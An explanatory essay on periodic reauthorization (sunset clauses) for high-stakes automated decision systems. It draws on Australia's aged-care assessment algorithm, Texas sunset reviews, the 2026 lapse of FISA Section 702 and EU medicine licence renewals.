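# Periodic Reauthorization of High-Stakes Automated Decision Systems

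## What periodic reauthorization is and what a renewal rule must decide

Periodic reauthorization is a rule under which permission to use something ends on a set date unless someone justifies it and the responsible body grants it again. Legislatures have long applied this rule to laws, powers and agencies through sunset clauses. For automated systems, permission to let software score, rank or classify people would expire every few years, and someone would have to justify the software again to a reviewer who could refuse. The difficulty is that the reviewer may no longer be able to refuse once people and institutions depend on the software.

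Home care for older people in Australia is a current example. An assessor asks a person about matters such as mobility, memory and continence, and records the answers in software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of funding for ongoing help at home, according to HelloCare (2025), a trade site for the sector. An assessor who thinks the level is wrong cannot change it. Under staff guidance from late 2025, included in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), assessors may use overrides only in a few cases, such as short-term and residential care, and may not move a person from, say, level 3 to level 4. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably,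 according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or establish how often they were wrong.

If the algorithm gives someone a level in November 2026, apparently nobody has to justify the algorithm again by November 2031 to keep using it. The government has announced an independent review, due in the first half of 2027. Independent reviewers must also check how well the Aged Care Act is working, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reporting on and reviewing the Act* attaches no expiry to those checks. The closest thing to an end date is in the *Aged Care Rules 2025*, the legal instrument that governs how officials set the levels. The rules lapse on 1 October 2035 unless the government remakes them, which it could probably do without anyone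 having measured whether the algorithm's levels match people's needs.

### Which systems count, and why a first approval goes stale

A high-stakes automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions with serious effects on people, such as release from prison, benefits, hiring or police attention. Without the words "strongly shapes", an agency could escape the definition by adding an official who signs whatever the software recommends. The U.S. House of Representatives' *TAG Act* (2024), a bill on government use of such systems, similarly covers automated systems that "determine or substantially influence" critical decisions.

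Limiting the category to systems with serious effects keeps it manageable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a guide to the US state bills of 2021, warned that one New Jersey definition would probably include the traffic estimates behind automatic lane closures. A California bill covered only high-risk uses that "materially impact a person". The technique a system uses is a poor guide to whether it belongs in the category. The Australian department insists that its algorithm is rule-based and not artificial intelligence, but the effect on a person who gets level 3 is the same either way.

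A broader rule also requires more renewals. The United States has no national act that defines automated administrative decisions (Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman, 2026, *United States*), but a 2024 federal inventory listed 2,133 uses of AI across 41 agencies. About 40 percent of these uses supported the agencies' internal work. If every listed use had to be renewed every five years, there would be more than 400 renewals a year, many for tools that make no decisions about people.

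Any approval rests on what the approver knew at the time, and the Australian case shows several ways that knowledge can become outdated. One is that the system's use can expand. In 2023 the department collected 22,002 trial assessments, and a consultancy, Taylor Fry, reviewed the data. It judged them mainly as a basis for a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25, without setting funding directly. Its brief did not include whether the software could work without a human decision-maker. The department later barred assessors from changing the ongoing home-support level, so the algorithm is now used in a way that Taylor Fry's review did not cover.

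The software and the law changed too. The department told the Ombudsman that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Since launch, the department has moved to let assessors reopen and amend assessments. Sector experts call this change a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*.

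Populations change even when a system's code does not. A tool fitted to the people who applied in 2023 may suit the applicants of 2030 less well if more of them live alone or have dementia. Alternatives also improve. The department built the Integrated Assessment Tool to replace an older screening form, but a better option than the tool may later become available, and the tool's advantage over the old form will then no longer matter. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations on government AI, that evaluation has to continue after deployment. However, ending permission to use a system requires a further rule, because evaluation alone leaves that permission in place.

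### The parts of a renewal rule

A renewal rule must settle seven things: the length of the term, the default at expiry, the burden of proof, who decides, the test, hold-over, and what follows a refusal. Australia's general regime for legislative instruments, which sets the end date of the Aged Care Rules, settles most of them. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025) explains how the regime works.

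The Australian term is ten years. Terms in US states typically run from four to twelve years, according to *Sunset Legislation in the States*. *The Regulatory Sunset Act* (2025), a model bill from the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, would end state regulations after five. A short term may expire before anyone has gathered useful evidence, but if the term is long, the software may have little in common with the version first approved by the time it is reviewed. The drafter also has to decide whether a change restarts the term. In Australia, an amendment does not move the end date. That seems the right choice for software, since approval of a system that is updated every month would otherwise never expire.

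The default determines whether the permission ends or continues if nobody decides by the deadline. Strictly, a rule is a reauthorization rule only if the permission ends. In an invented example, a county uses software to rank families who are waiting for emergency housing, and its permission runs to 31 December 2031. Reviewers find that the software places families faster than caseworkers did, but ranks families with patchy rent records too low. Four members of the county board want to keep the software and the other four want to stop it. A tied motion fails, so the default determines whether the county can keep using the software.

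If permission ends by default, the supporters need a motion to renew. It fails four to four, and on 1 January caseworkers rank the list by hand. If permission continues by default, the opponents need a motion to stop. It also fails four to four, and the software ranks the list. The findings and votes are the same in both cases, so the default decides the outcome. It also decides the outcome if the board never meets, because the software then stops under the first rule and continues under the second.

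The burden of proof determines whether the party that wants to continue using the system or the party that wants to stop must produce the evidence at renewal. This matters most where evidence is missing. According to Open Forum's commentary *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, no studies show how well the integrated assessments predict the services people receive and how they fare. That gap would favor renewal if critics carried the burden, and count against it if the department did. One practical reason to place the burden on the department is that, as the operator, it holds the records and can commission the study.

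A renewal rule must also settle who decides. Under the Pacific Legal Foundation's model, the legislature grants renewal by joint resolution. Under the Australian regime, the agency that administers an instrument normally reviews it and arranges its replacement, with parliamentary scrutiny afterwards. An agency knows its own system best, but it is also the least likely to conclude that it should stop using the system.

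Australia's Attorney-General's Department describes the test there as whether the instrument is still needed and fit for purpose. For an automated system, a drafter could also require a maximum error rate, similar accuracy across groups of people, or a comparison with the best available alternative. "Still needed" is a weak test on its own because an agency that has dismantled every other way of doing the work will always pass it.

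Hold-over is lawful continued use after the expiry date, for example while a reviewer finishes a late review. A generous hold-over clause can reverse the default. If the invented county may use its software "until the review is complete", the software stays in use however long the review takes, and its supporters have a reason to let the review run late. Australia has a more limited rule, under which the Attorney-General can issue a certificate deferring an instrument's end date by up to two years. The Attorney-General must give reasons and register the certificate before the original end date, and a certificate cannot revive an instrument that has already lapsed.

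Finally, the rule must decide what a reviewer can do besides renew. Reviewers in US states can recommend that a law or board end, continue unchanged, or continue with changes. The third option is conditional renewal, which lets a system continue only if its operator makes stated changes. The county board could have used it to break its tie, by renewing for a year if the vendor corrected the treatment of rent records. The rule should also name a fallback, a working human or technical alternative that can take over if the reviewer refuses renewal, so that families aren't left waiting with nobody to rank the list.

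### Checks that leave the permission in place

Several other checks resemble reauthorization, and some also follow a schedule. Reassessment is a repeated study of a system's effects. Revalidation is a repeated statistical test of whether a predictive tool is still accurate and treats groups alike. Neither by itself ends permission to use the system, so an operator can publish a poor result and keep using it.

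| Kind of check | What starts it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic reauthorization | A date fixed in advance | Permission ends |
| Continuous monitoring | Nothing; it runs all the time | Use continues |
| Event-triggered review | An update, an incident or a run of complaints | Use continues, unless the rule suspends it |
| Reassessment | Usually a date | Use continues |
| Revalidation | Usually a date | Use continues |

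Monitoring is better than a fixed expiry date at catching problems early, because the date may be years away when the software starts misclassifying people. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies track the number and kinds of challenges to automated decisions, since a high rate may indicate flaws that warrant redesigning or even withdrawing the system.

Reviews triggered by an event have a different weakness, because someone has to recognise the event. Many bills require a new assessment when a system "meaningfully" changes. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that software that learns from incoming data changes constantly, so lawmakers need clear criteria for which changes count, and the answer may differ between systems. An operator who wants to avoid a review will call each update minor. A fixed renewal date applies however the operator classifies its updates, and it also covers cases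 where the software stayed the same but the population changed. The methods are easy to combine, since monitoring can supply the evidence for renewal and a major incident can bring the date forward.

### The case for a fixed date and the case against

The main argument for an expiry date is that it forces a decision nobody would otherwise make. To stop a running system, an official has to find the time, gather evidence and accept the blame if the replacement is worse, whereas leaving it alone requires nothing. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), a report for the US Congress, describes sunset as an "action-forcing mechanism" backed by the threat of elimination. The date also gives outsiders time to prepare. Australia's Attorney-General has to table a list of expiring instruments in Parliament about 18 months before they expire, which is long enough for a critic to commission a study.

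Periodic reauthorization works only if people believe the threat of expiry. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* recommends that legislatures require an affirmative vote, avoid automatic extensions, and stagger reviews in waves to recreate a disciplining effect it associates with the early years of sunset laws. If that effect does wear off, renewal can become a ritual in which the same file is resubmitted and signed again. Australia's regime could invite this, because either House of Parliament can resolve to roll an instrument over for another ten years without anyone having to remake it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel cautions agencies that a rollover may not save them any work, because a controversial motion can go to committee or fail.

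The plainer objection is that renewal takes work and time. The same office reports that agencies frequently underestimate how much, and warns that missing a deadline can have significant legal and other consequences. Those warnings are about legal texts. Renewing software would also require testing, access to data and probably an outside evaluator, and a small agency that fell behind could lose a useful system through poor planning.

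Expiry dates also create uncertainty for people who have done nothing wrong. Brookings' *Agencies should plan now for future efforts to automatically sunset their rules* argues that agencies should reconsider a rule when the facts warrant it, and should say in advance that the rule should not lapse automatically. The argument is based on US Supreme Court doctrine that an agency reversing a policy must take account of serious reliance on the old one. It is stronger for benefits, because a person who has arranged care around a funding level needs to know that the level won't change merely because an administrative deadline passes. It is weaker where the system's errors harm the same people who rely on it. A rule can also protect existing recipients while stopping the software from making new decisions.

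A deeper problem for the reviewer is that a system becomes harder to refuse as an agency comes to rely on it. Before adoption, refusal causes little disruption because the staff who do the work by hand are still there. Five years later, some have left, other databases depend on the software's output, and managers have planned budgets around it. Refusal now carries a withdrawal cost, the one-off cost of stopping a system, including disruption, replacement and lost skills. A reviewer can reasonably renew a system they would have rejected at the outset, even if it has not improved, because the withdrawal cost is so high. An operator who foresees this has less reason to fix the system's faults. Landau and colleagues want designers to build in an "off-ramp", a way to leave automated decision-making, but they concede that taking it is very hard once an agency has put considerable resources into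 development.

Australia's national audit office reports in *Aged Care Single Assessment System* that the department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for aged-care assessments in December 2024. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. Anyone who withdrew the algorithm would almost immediately need another way to set funding levels for these people. A fallback is more readily available here than in most cases, since assessors still examine each person's needs and, as recently as May 2025, official guidance let them adjust the tool's result. By 2035 many of those assessors will have retired, and their successors may never have set a level themselves.

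## Sunset clauses in US law: state agencies and foreign surveillance

In the 1970s, American legislatures began requiring periodic renewal of existing institutions, many of which already had staff, budgets and people who relied on them. State sunset laws apply this requirement to whole agencies, while Congress applies it to particular powers, including the legal authority for a surveillance program that officials say protects American lives. Congress let that authority lapse in June 2026.

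William O. Douglas proposed the idea behind sunset laws in the 1930s, before the term existed, when he chaired the federal stock market regulator. He told President Franklin Roosevelt that every agency should close within ten years of its creation, because otherwise the industries it regulated would capture it. Douglas recalled, in a passage McMurtry quotes, that Roosevelt "would always roar with delight" but never acted on it. Four decades later, the Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, took up the idea after a frustrating attempt to reform the state's regulators. Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976, and by 1982, 36 states had one.

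### How a review works in Texas

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977, and several later proposals for a federal sunset commission copied it. State law sets a date on which an agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. *Sunset in Texas* (2025), a guide from the Sunset Advisory Commission, which runs the reviews, lists 134 agencies and other entities due for review over the next 12 years, or about 22 every two years.

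A round of reviews lasts almost two years. In the current round, the commission posted the agencies' self-evaluation reports in September 2025. Each agency's report describes its work, supplies performance data and names problems it sees in itself. The commission's staff then do their own research, starting with whether the state still needs the agency. They also take public comments, which at this stage are confidential and not shared with the agency. This presumably makes it easier for people who depend on the agency to criticize it.

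The staff publish a report with recommendations. The commission of ten legislators and two members of the public holds a hearing where the agency responds and anyone may testify. It then meets again to vote, and reports to the legislature in February 2027. Lawmakers have until June to pass, rewrite or reject a bill for each agency, and the governor can veto it. If no bill becomes law, the agency closes, with up to a year to wind up, unless lawmakers move its work elsewhere.

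The agency therefore supplies much of the evidence but does not judge it. This arrangement is stronger than Australia's, where the agency that administers a legal instrument normally also reviews it. But it has gaps, since Texas reviews its river authorities and the agencies created by its constitution but cannot abolish them through this process.

Under the statutory review criteria, reviewers now ask whether an agency uses artificial intelligence, how it oversees those systems, and how they affect its ability to do its job. This brings some high-stakes software into a process that can end in the agency's closure, but lawmakers are unlikely to shut a prison department because one of its risk scores works badly. If they continue the department, it can keep using the software for another 12 years unless they write a condition about the software into the bill.

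### What Texas ended and what it kept

The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (about 7 percent of reviews) and abolished another 54 (about 9 percent) while transferring or consolidating their functions. An agency's chance of eventually closing is higher than the rate per review, because most agencies are reviewed more than once.

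Older counts look inconsistent with this one. McMurtry reports the commission's 2001 figures, and the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission* (2011) gives the 2009 figures.

| Year of count | Abolished | Transferred or consolidated | Total | Estimated savings to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 44 | 11 | 55 | $720 million |
| 2009 | 58 | 12 | 70 | $784 million |
| 2025 | 42 | 54 | 96 | $1.1 billion |

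A running total of abolished agencies cannot fall from 58 to 42, so the older counts evidently included many agencies whose work another body had taken over. The combined total is more reliable, and it suggests that another body now does at least part of the work of most agencies Texas has closed.

The commission's savings figures, which rest on its own estimates, warrant more caution. In 2001 it estimated a return of $42.50 for every dollar spent on reviews. It now estimates $17, though the two figures start from different years. For the 2025 session it projects net savings of about $135 million over five years. A plan to place prisoners in rehabilitation programs sooner accounts for more than $147 million before subtracting costs elsewhere. If the prison department carries out that plan slowly, most of the projected savings disappear.

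The Texas Lottery Commission shows how a refusal to renew can work. Reviewers found that it had often been passive in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. In 2025 lawmakers abolished it by declining to pass its sunset bill. They passed a separate law that moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation and ordered a limited review of the lottery in 2028–29. Lawmakers could refuse to renew the commission because another agency could take over its work. But that kind of fallback can become overloaded. When the Sunset Advisory Commission reviewed the licensing department in 2020–21, it found that decades of taking in new or troubled programs had already stretched the department.

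In 2009 the sunset bill for the Texas Department of Transportation failed, which by default would have closed the department. According to the Texas Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, lawmakers needed a short special session to keep it going. An agency that has seen such a rescue has less reason to fear its own deadline.

Texas has found it much easier to end licensing rules that few people depended on. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, sunset reviews led the state to eliminate 68 types of licenses, registrations and permits in low-risk fields, including those for cemetery brokers and guard dog trainers. More than 100,000 businesses and individuals held them, but the state did not have to replace any service when it stopped issuing them.

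Since 2001, 80 percent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. Some affect decisions as serious as any that software makes. For example, the commission found that the Board of Pardons and Paroles did not consistently collect the data it needed for its decisions, and lawmakers required the board to collect and analyze that data and use the findings to train its staff. An ordinary audit could have recommended the same thing, but a sunset review produces a bill that lawmakers must address.

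### Why some states gave up

By 1990, 12 of the 36 states with sunset laws had stopped using them. Richard Kearney, whose survey of the states McMurtry summarizes, attributed this to the money and time the reviews took, heavy lobbying by vested interests, low citizen participation, and disappointment that so few agencies closed. Kearney also found that the reviews had led to some terminations and, more often, to changes in how agencies worked.

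A 1992 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures helps explain why some states kept their sunset laws. States satisfied with sunset tended to shift their focus from occupational licensing boards to major agencies, play down the goal of termination, and pay for enough staff to do thorough reviews. McMurtry argues that the threat of termination gives these reviews special clout even when legislatures rarely carry it out.

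That claim is plausible, but the surveys cannot establish it because they mostly record what states did and how satisfied they were. Georgia, Indiana and Kansas would provide a better test because, according to McMurtry, they continued systematic evaluations after automatic termination ended. If agencies there improved as much as agencies in Texas, the expiry date would add little. The available counts show only which states kept a sunset law, and they are uncertain. McMurtry found at least 18 active laws in 2002, while the Congressional Research Service found 24 in a 2009 survey, partly because the categories differ and a few states, including Florida and Connecticut, had reinstated their laws. Texas nearly abolished its sunset commission in 1993.

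Congress never adopted a general sunset law, although the Senate passed a bill to create one by 87 votes to 1 in 1978. Critics of later bills argued that the reviews would create an enormous workload and so become perfunctory, and that expiry dates would especially threaten programs for the most vulnerable people, who would lose most if Congress missed a deadline. These objections readily apply to software that allocates benefits. Congress does put expiry dates on individual powers, and the best-known example is a surveillance law.

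### Section 702 and its two kinds of renewal

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires the government to get a court order for each person it wants to monitor for intelligence purposes. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, is an exception for foreigners outside the United States. It lets intelligence agencies collect these foreigners' calls, emails and other messages from American communications companies without a separate order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

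The program needs permission from both a court and Congress. Every year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, reviews those procedures and can approve them for up to one year. Every few years, Congress must also decide whether the power should exist. The court checks whether the program follows the law, so only Congress can refuse renewal because the program is no longer worthwhile.

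The main dispute is over Americans' messages. When a foreign target writes to an American, the agencies collect the message. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can then search the stored messages for the American's name or email address without a warrant. Privacy groups want to require court approval for these searches, a change that would not affect the collection itself.

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, in January 2018 and in April 2024, and set a new end date each time. The 2012 renewal made no substantive changes, so a deadline does not guarantee reform, but the later two did. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) says Congress has generally made its amendments to the law when renewing it. In 2018 lawmakers required the Attorney General to adopt search procedures consistent with the Constitution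 and limited how the FBI could search. They also restricted the collection of messages that mention a target but are not to or from one, though they left the government a way to restart it.

### What the 2024 renewal changed

In 2024 Congress closed that route. It also required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or attorney before searching for an American, and to write down the facts that justified the search. A search for an elected official, a political candidate or a news organization needs approval from the FBI's deputy director. The law bars searches whose only purpose is to find evidence of a crime. Most of these rules have exceptions for emergencies or threats to life. Staff must train every year, and the FBI must impose escalating penalties for repeated mistakes.

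Other amendments expanded the program. Congress let the government compel help from more companies, including service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. It added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. It also told the government to enable checks of all foreigners being processed for travel to the United States against the collected data. A deadline produces a bill that supporters badly want to pass, and lawmakers can use that bill to strengthen a program as readily as to weaken it.

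The amendment to add the warrant requirement failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie. Because Section 702 had an expiry date, its supporters needed a majority to renew it at all. But once there was a renewal bill, anyone who wanted to change its terms also needed a majority.

FBI searches for Americans' data fell about 95 percent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. They then rose by about a third, to 7,413 in 2025, although the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said they had "slightly increased", according to the anoni.net community.

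The fall is large enough that it probably reflects a real change in how the FBI works, but the 2024 law does not explain all of it, because its approval rules largely put into statute procedures that the FBI had already adopted internally. The FBI may have adopted them partly because renewal was approaching, which would still count in favor of the deadline, but pressure from the court or from bad publicity could have had the same effect. Congress recognized this problem and ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to report which reforms had improved compliance, and whether each had come from Congress, the court, the Attorney General or the FBI itself. The totals alone do not show this, or how many of the remaining searches were justified.

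Both sides can cite the low number. Opponents of a warrant rule can argue that internal approval cut searches so far that the rule may be unnecessary. Supporters can argue that a court could handle 7,413 requests a year, or about 20 a day, much more easily than more than 300 a day. Christopher Wray, the FBI's director at the time of the 2024 renewal, raised a more serious objection to a warrant rule, which does not depend on volume. He said that agents usually run these searches early in an investigation, before they can show probable cause, the standard for a warrant. If he is right, a warrant rule would prevent many searches rather than delay them, and the disagreement is about whether the FBI should be able to run those searches at all.

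In February 2025 a federal trial judge went further than Congress had, ruling that the government generally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about an American. The judge still allowed the evidence in that case because the agents had acted in good faith.

Some of the safeguards had expiry dates too. The 2024 law required the FBI to audit every search for an American within 180 days. That duty was to end after two years, or when the Attorney General certified that the FBI had its own auditing process. A drafter who sets an end date for permission to use software should check that the monitoring rules last at least as long.

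### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 law set an end date of 20 April 2026. As that date approached, a bipartisan group of lawmakers refused to support renewal without a warrant requirement. In *Keep Pushing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) describes a late-night standoff that ended in a ten-day extension. Congress then moved the date again, to 12 June. Divided legislatures often postpone such deadlines, and France has also moved the end date of its algorithmic video surveillance.

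In early June a procedural vote to extend the Section 702 surveillance program failed in the Senate when seven Republicans joined Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House did not pass a short-term extension, and Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that members then left for a recess. Section 702 expired the next day for the first time in its history.

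Objections to the program itself were only part of the reason Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expired. President Donald Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing finance official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, says Democratic support for the law collapsed as a result. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump for tying the renewal to an unrelated voting bill. Unlike the voting bill, Democrats' distrust of Pulte was somewhat relevant to whether to grant a surveillance power, since safeguards depend on the people who run them. A deadline gives bargaining power to anyone whose vote is needed, whether or not they care about the expiring law.

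### Why the collection continued

The lapse did not stop the surveillance, because when Congress created Section 702, it provided that orders and directives already in force when the law ended would last until their own expiry dates. The court had reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026. Its order is classified, but the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that it runs until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the repeal.

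During that time the program works much as before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Companies must still comply with existing directives, and the law still protects them from lawsuits for doing so. A company can challenge a directive before the surveillance court, which can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys an order. The court had already decided in 2008 that directives issued under the temporary law that preceded Section 702 remained binding after that law expired in February of that year.

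A hold-over like this reasonably prevents a missed vote from cutting off intelligence overnight, but its length depends on the date of the certification. The government obtained a new one-year approval only weeks before the April deadline, so the hold-over was close to its maximum length. If the approval had been due to expire in July, Congress would have faced a real cutoff within weeks. An agency could prolong its use of software in the same way by signing a one-year contract or approval just before its permission expires. Australia's rule is stricter in one respect, because the Attorney-General must issue a reasoned certificate to defer an instrument's end date, whereas the American hold-over is automatic.

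### Whether dependence made the deadline hollow

Officials describe the Section 702 program as close to indispensable. According to the government, more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, relies on information collected under it. The anoni.net community reports that three senior officials, including the Attorney General and the head of the Central Intelligence Agency, warned Congress in a joint letter in November 2026 that delay would endanger people at home and troops abroad.

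The 60 percent figure shows heavy use, but not how much of that information the agencies could get another way or how much changes a decision. It also comes from the government, which wants renewal and keeps most of the evidence secret, so outsiders cannot easily check it. More importantly, the figure is about collecting foreigners' messages, while the main dispute is about searching them for Americans. The president's brief could depend heavily on the collection even if the FBI never searched it for an American without a warrant. A reviewer of an automated system should look for the same distinction. For example, a benefits agency may depend on software to sort applications without depending on the part that flags people for fraud.

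Congress let the law expire in June, but this is weak evidence against the idea that dependence makes refusal impossible, because members who voted against the extension did not have to give up the intelligence. The Congressional Research Service had told Congress in July 2025 that existing court orders would outlast a sunset. The lapse therefore shows that lawmakers will miss a deadline when the consequences are small. It shows much less clearly what they would do if the collection were about to stop.

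After the certification expires, the government would fall back on the ordinary procedure from 1978. It would generally have to apply to the court for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. If it did so for only a tenth of its 2025 targets, the court would receive about 35,000 applications. In May 2007, the court began requiring similar approval for each target in an earlier program. The Bush administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and by August Congress had passed a temporary law to remove the requirement.

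Planning for a shutdown started late. On 6 June 2026, six days before the repeal, the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies identify which targets they might lose and other ways to collect the intelligence. Congress could have required that analysis before any of the earlier renewals, and it would have made the 60 percent figure far more informative. The senators also asked for a draft executive order, if necessary, authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. If a president could lawfully do that, Congress's refusal to renew the law would do much less to limit surveillance.

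### Where renewal stands in December 2026

Congress had not restored Section 702 by early December 2026. Supporters want to restore it before January, when Democrats will take control of both chambers. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Republican Senator Mike Rounds has described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In December 2023, Congress also used the defense bill to extend the program for four months.

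Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants to act quickly, because "a very different 702" would emerge from the next Congress. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has long pressed for a warrant requirement, opposes renewal before January without major reforms and told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close. More than 25 civil society groups have objected to the plan to include renewal in the defense bill. Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026) reports that dozens of House members from both parties have asked for a separate vote. If renewal is part of the defense bill, a member who opposes it has to vote against the whole bill.

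One bill before Congress would extend Section 702 unchanged. Another would add a warrant requirement and narrow the range of companies that must help with the surveillance. Congress could also restore the power with no end date. If it does nothing, the agencies will lose the program when the certification expires in March 2027, and the government will have to apply for individual orders or find another legal basis for the surveillance.

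## Drug licences: the European five-year renewal and American re-reviews

Drug regulators decide, one product at a time, whether a medicine's benefits still outweigh its risks, a narrower question than Congress faces when it
 considers renewing a surveillance power, which it can refuse to do for any reason that wins enough votes. The European Union has long set expiry dates for permission to sell medicines, as it has for pesticide approvals and medical device certificates. In late 2026 it adopted a law that removes the expiry date for most medicines but keeps a short renewal cycle for those approved on incomplete evidence. The United States never adopted routine expiry for drugs and has had to find other ways to remove those that nobody had shown to work.

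### One renewal after five years

A marketing authorisation is the licence a company needs to sell a medicine. For medicines licensed across the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the evidence and the European Commission makes the decision. Under the rule still in use, the authorisation lasts five years. The company then has to apply for renewal, and the regulator reassesses the benefits and risks. Once renewed, the authorisation normally has no end date. EMA's *Guideline on the processing of renewals in the centralised procedure* (2016) describes one exception, in which the regulator can require one more five-year renewal because of safety concerns, for example if too few patients have taken the medicine.

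If the Commission authorised a medicine on 1 March 2020, the company had to apply for renewal by 1 June 2024, at least nine months before the five years ran out. By then it had little more than four years of experience to report. If it did not apply, the authorisation ended by law on 1 March 2025. Even a company whose authorisation was suspended had to apply, EMA explains. The authorisation therefore ends by default, and the company bears the burden of proof for keeping it, but usually only once in a medicine's life. National authorities follow the same rule for medicines they license themselves, according to guidance from their coordination group, CMDh (2023).

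Before a reform in 2004, companies in Europe had to renew a medicine's authorisation every five years for as long as they sold it. Lawmakers cut this to one renewal, and regulators then had to decide when a second was justified. When EMA consulted on draft criteria for that decision, the French manufacturer LFB asked why a doubtful medicine should wait another five years for its next review, when regulators could monitor it until the doubt was resolved and renew it then. EMA replied that the law did not allow this. It also confirmed that once an authorisation has unlimited validity, nobody can force it back into the renewal cycle. At the first renewal, a regulator therefore had to choose between another five years, which might be much too long, and permanently removing the end date.

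The obvious test of the rule is how many renewals regulators refused and how many led them to change an authorisation. EMA's announcement of the reform calls the burden of renewals unnecessary but gives neither figure. Even accurate figures would be hard to interpret. Very few refusals could mean that regulators approved renewals as a formality, or that they had already dealt with dangerous medicines by other means. Some companies also let authorisations lapse because a medicine no longer sells, and others may do so because they expect a refusal. The new law should make these cases easier to tell apart, because its compromise text requires a company that does not apply for renewal to give detailed reasons and declare whether they concern harm, lack of effect or commerce.

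### Why Europe is dropping the date

Negotiators agreed on the reform on 11 December 2025. The member states' governments adopted it in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026). The European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November, and the texts appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 December. They enter into force on 23 December 2026, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a network for research on children's medicines. Most provisions apply only from December 2028.

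From then on, an ordinary authorisation will have no end date. EMA says this avoids unnecessary administrative work, except where its scientific committees see a safety need for renewal. The argument depends on the monitoring regulators already do between approval and renewal. They collect reports of suspected side effects, assess companies' periodic safety reports, and can order new studies. If these show that a medicine does more harm than good, regulators can suspend or revoke the authorisation without waiting for the five-year renewal.

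EFPIA (2026), the trade body for large drug companies in Europe, makes the same case. It adds factory inspections and the approval of product changes to the list of continuing checks, and notes that the United States, Canada and Japan do not require renewals. EFPIA's members would save money under the reform, so its support is unsurprising. The comparison shows that a drug regulator can work without routine expiry, but it doesn't show that those countries remove ineffective drugs as quickly as Europe does.

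The reform keeps some end dates. The exceptions below apply to medicines licensed for the whole EU and come from the compromise texts that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in February 2026.

| Type of authorisation | Existing rule | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Five years, then normally unlimited after one renewal | Unlimited, unless the Commission sets a five-year term at approval on safety grounds |
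| Exceptional circumstances, where full data cannot be obtained | Five years, with a yearly reassessment | Reassessment within two years, then at intervals that depend on risk |
| Conditional, where the company still owes data | One year, renewable | One year, renewable yearly for three years and every two years after that |

A company with a five-year term must still apply nine months before it ends. If it applies on time, the authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides. After one renewal, the authorisation has no time limit. National authorities get a similar power to set a five-year term for safety reasons. The parallel Council of the EU text on nationally licensed medicines also keeps a five-year term for those approved in exceptional circumstances. *New Rules on the Validity of Marketing Authorisations for Medicinal Products* (2026), a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu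 Advogados, notes that existing law also ends an authorisation if the company does not sell the medicine for three years. The reform gives authorities more discretion over that rule.

A serious objection to the main exception is that the Commission has to impose the five-year term when it grants the authorisation, which is when it knows least about how the medicine behaves in ordinary use. Under the old rule, regulators reviewed every medicine a second time, so they did not have to predict which ones would need it. If an unexpected doubt arises in year three of an unlimited authorisation, they can still act, but they have to start the review themselves.

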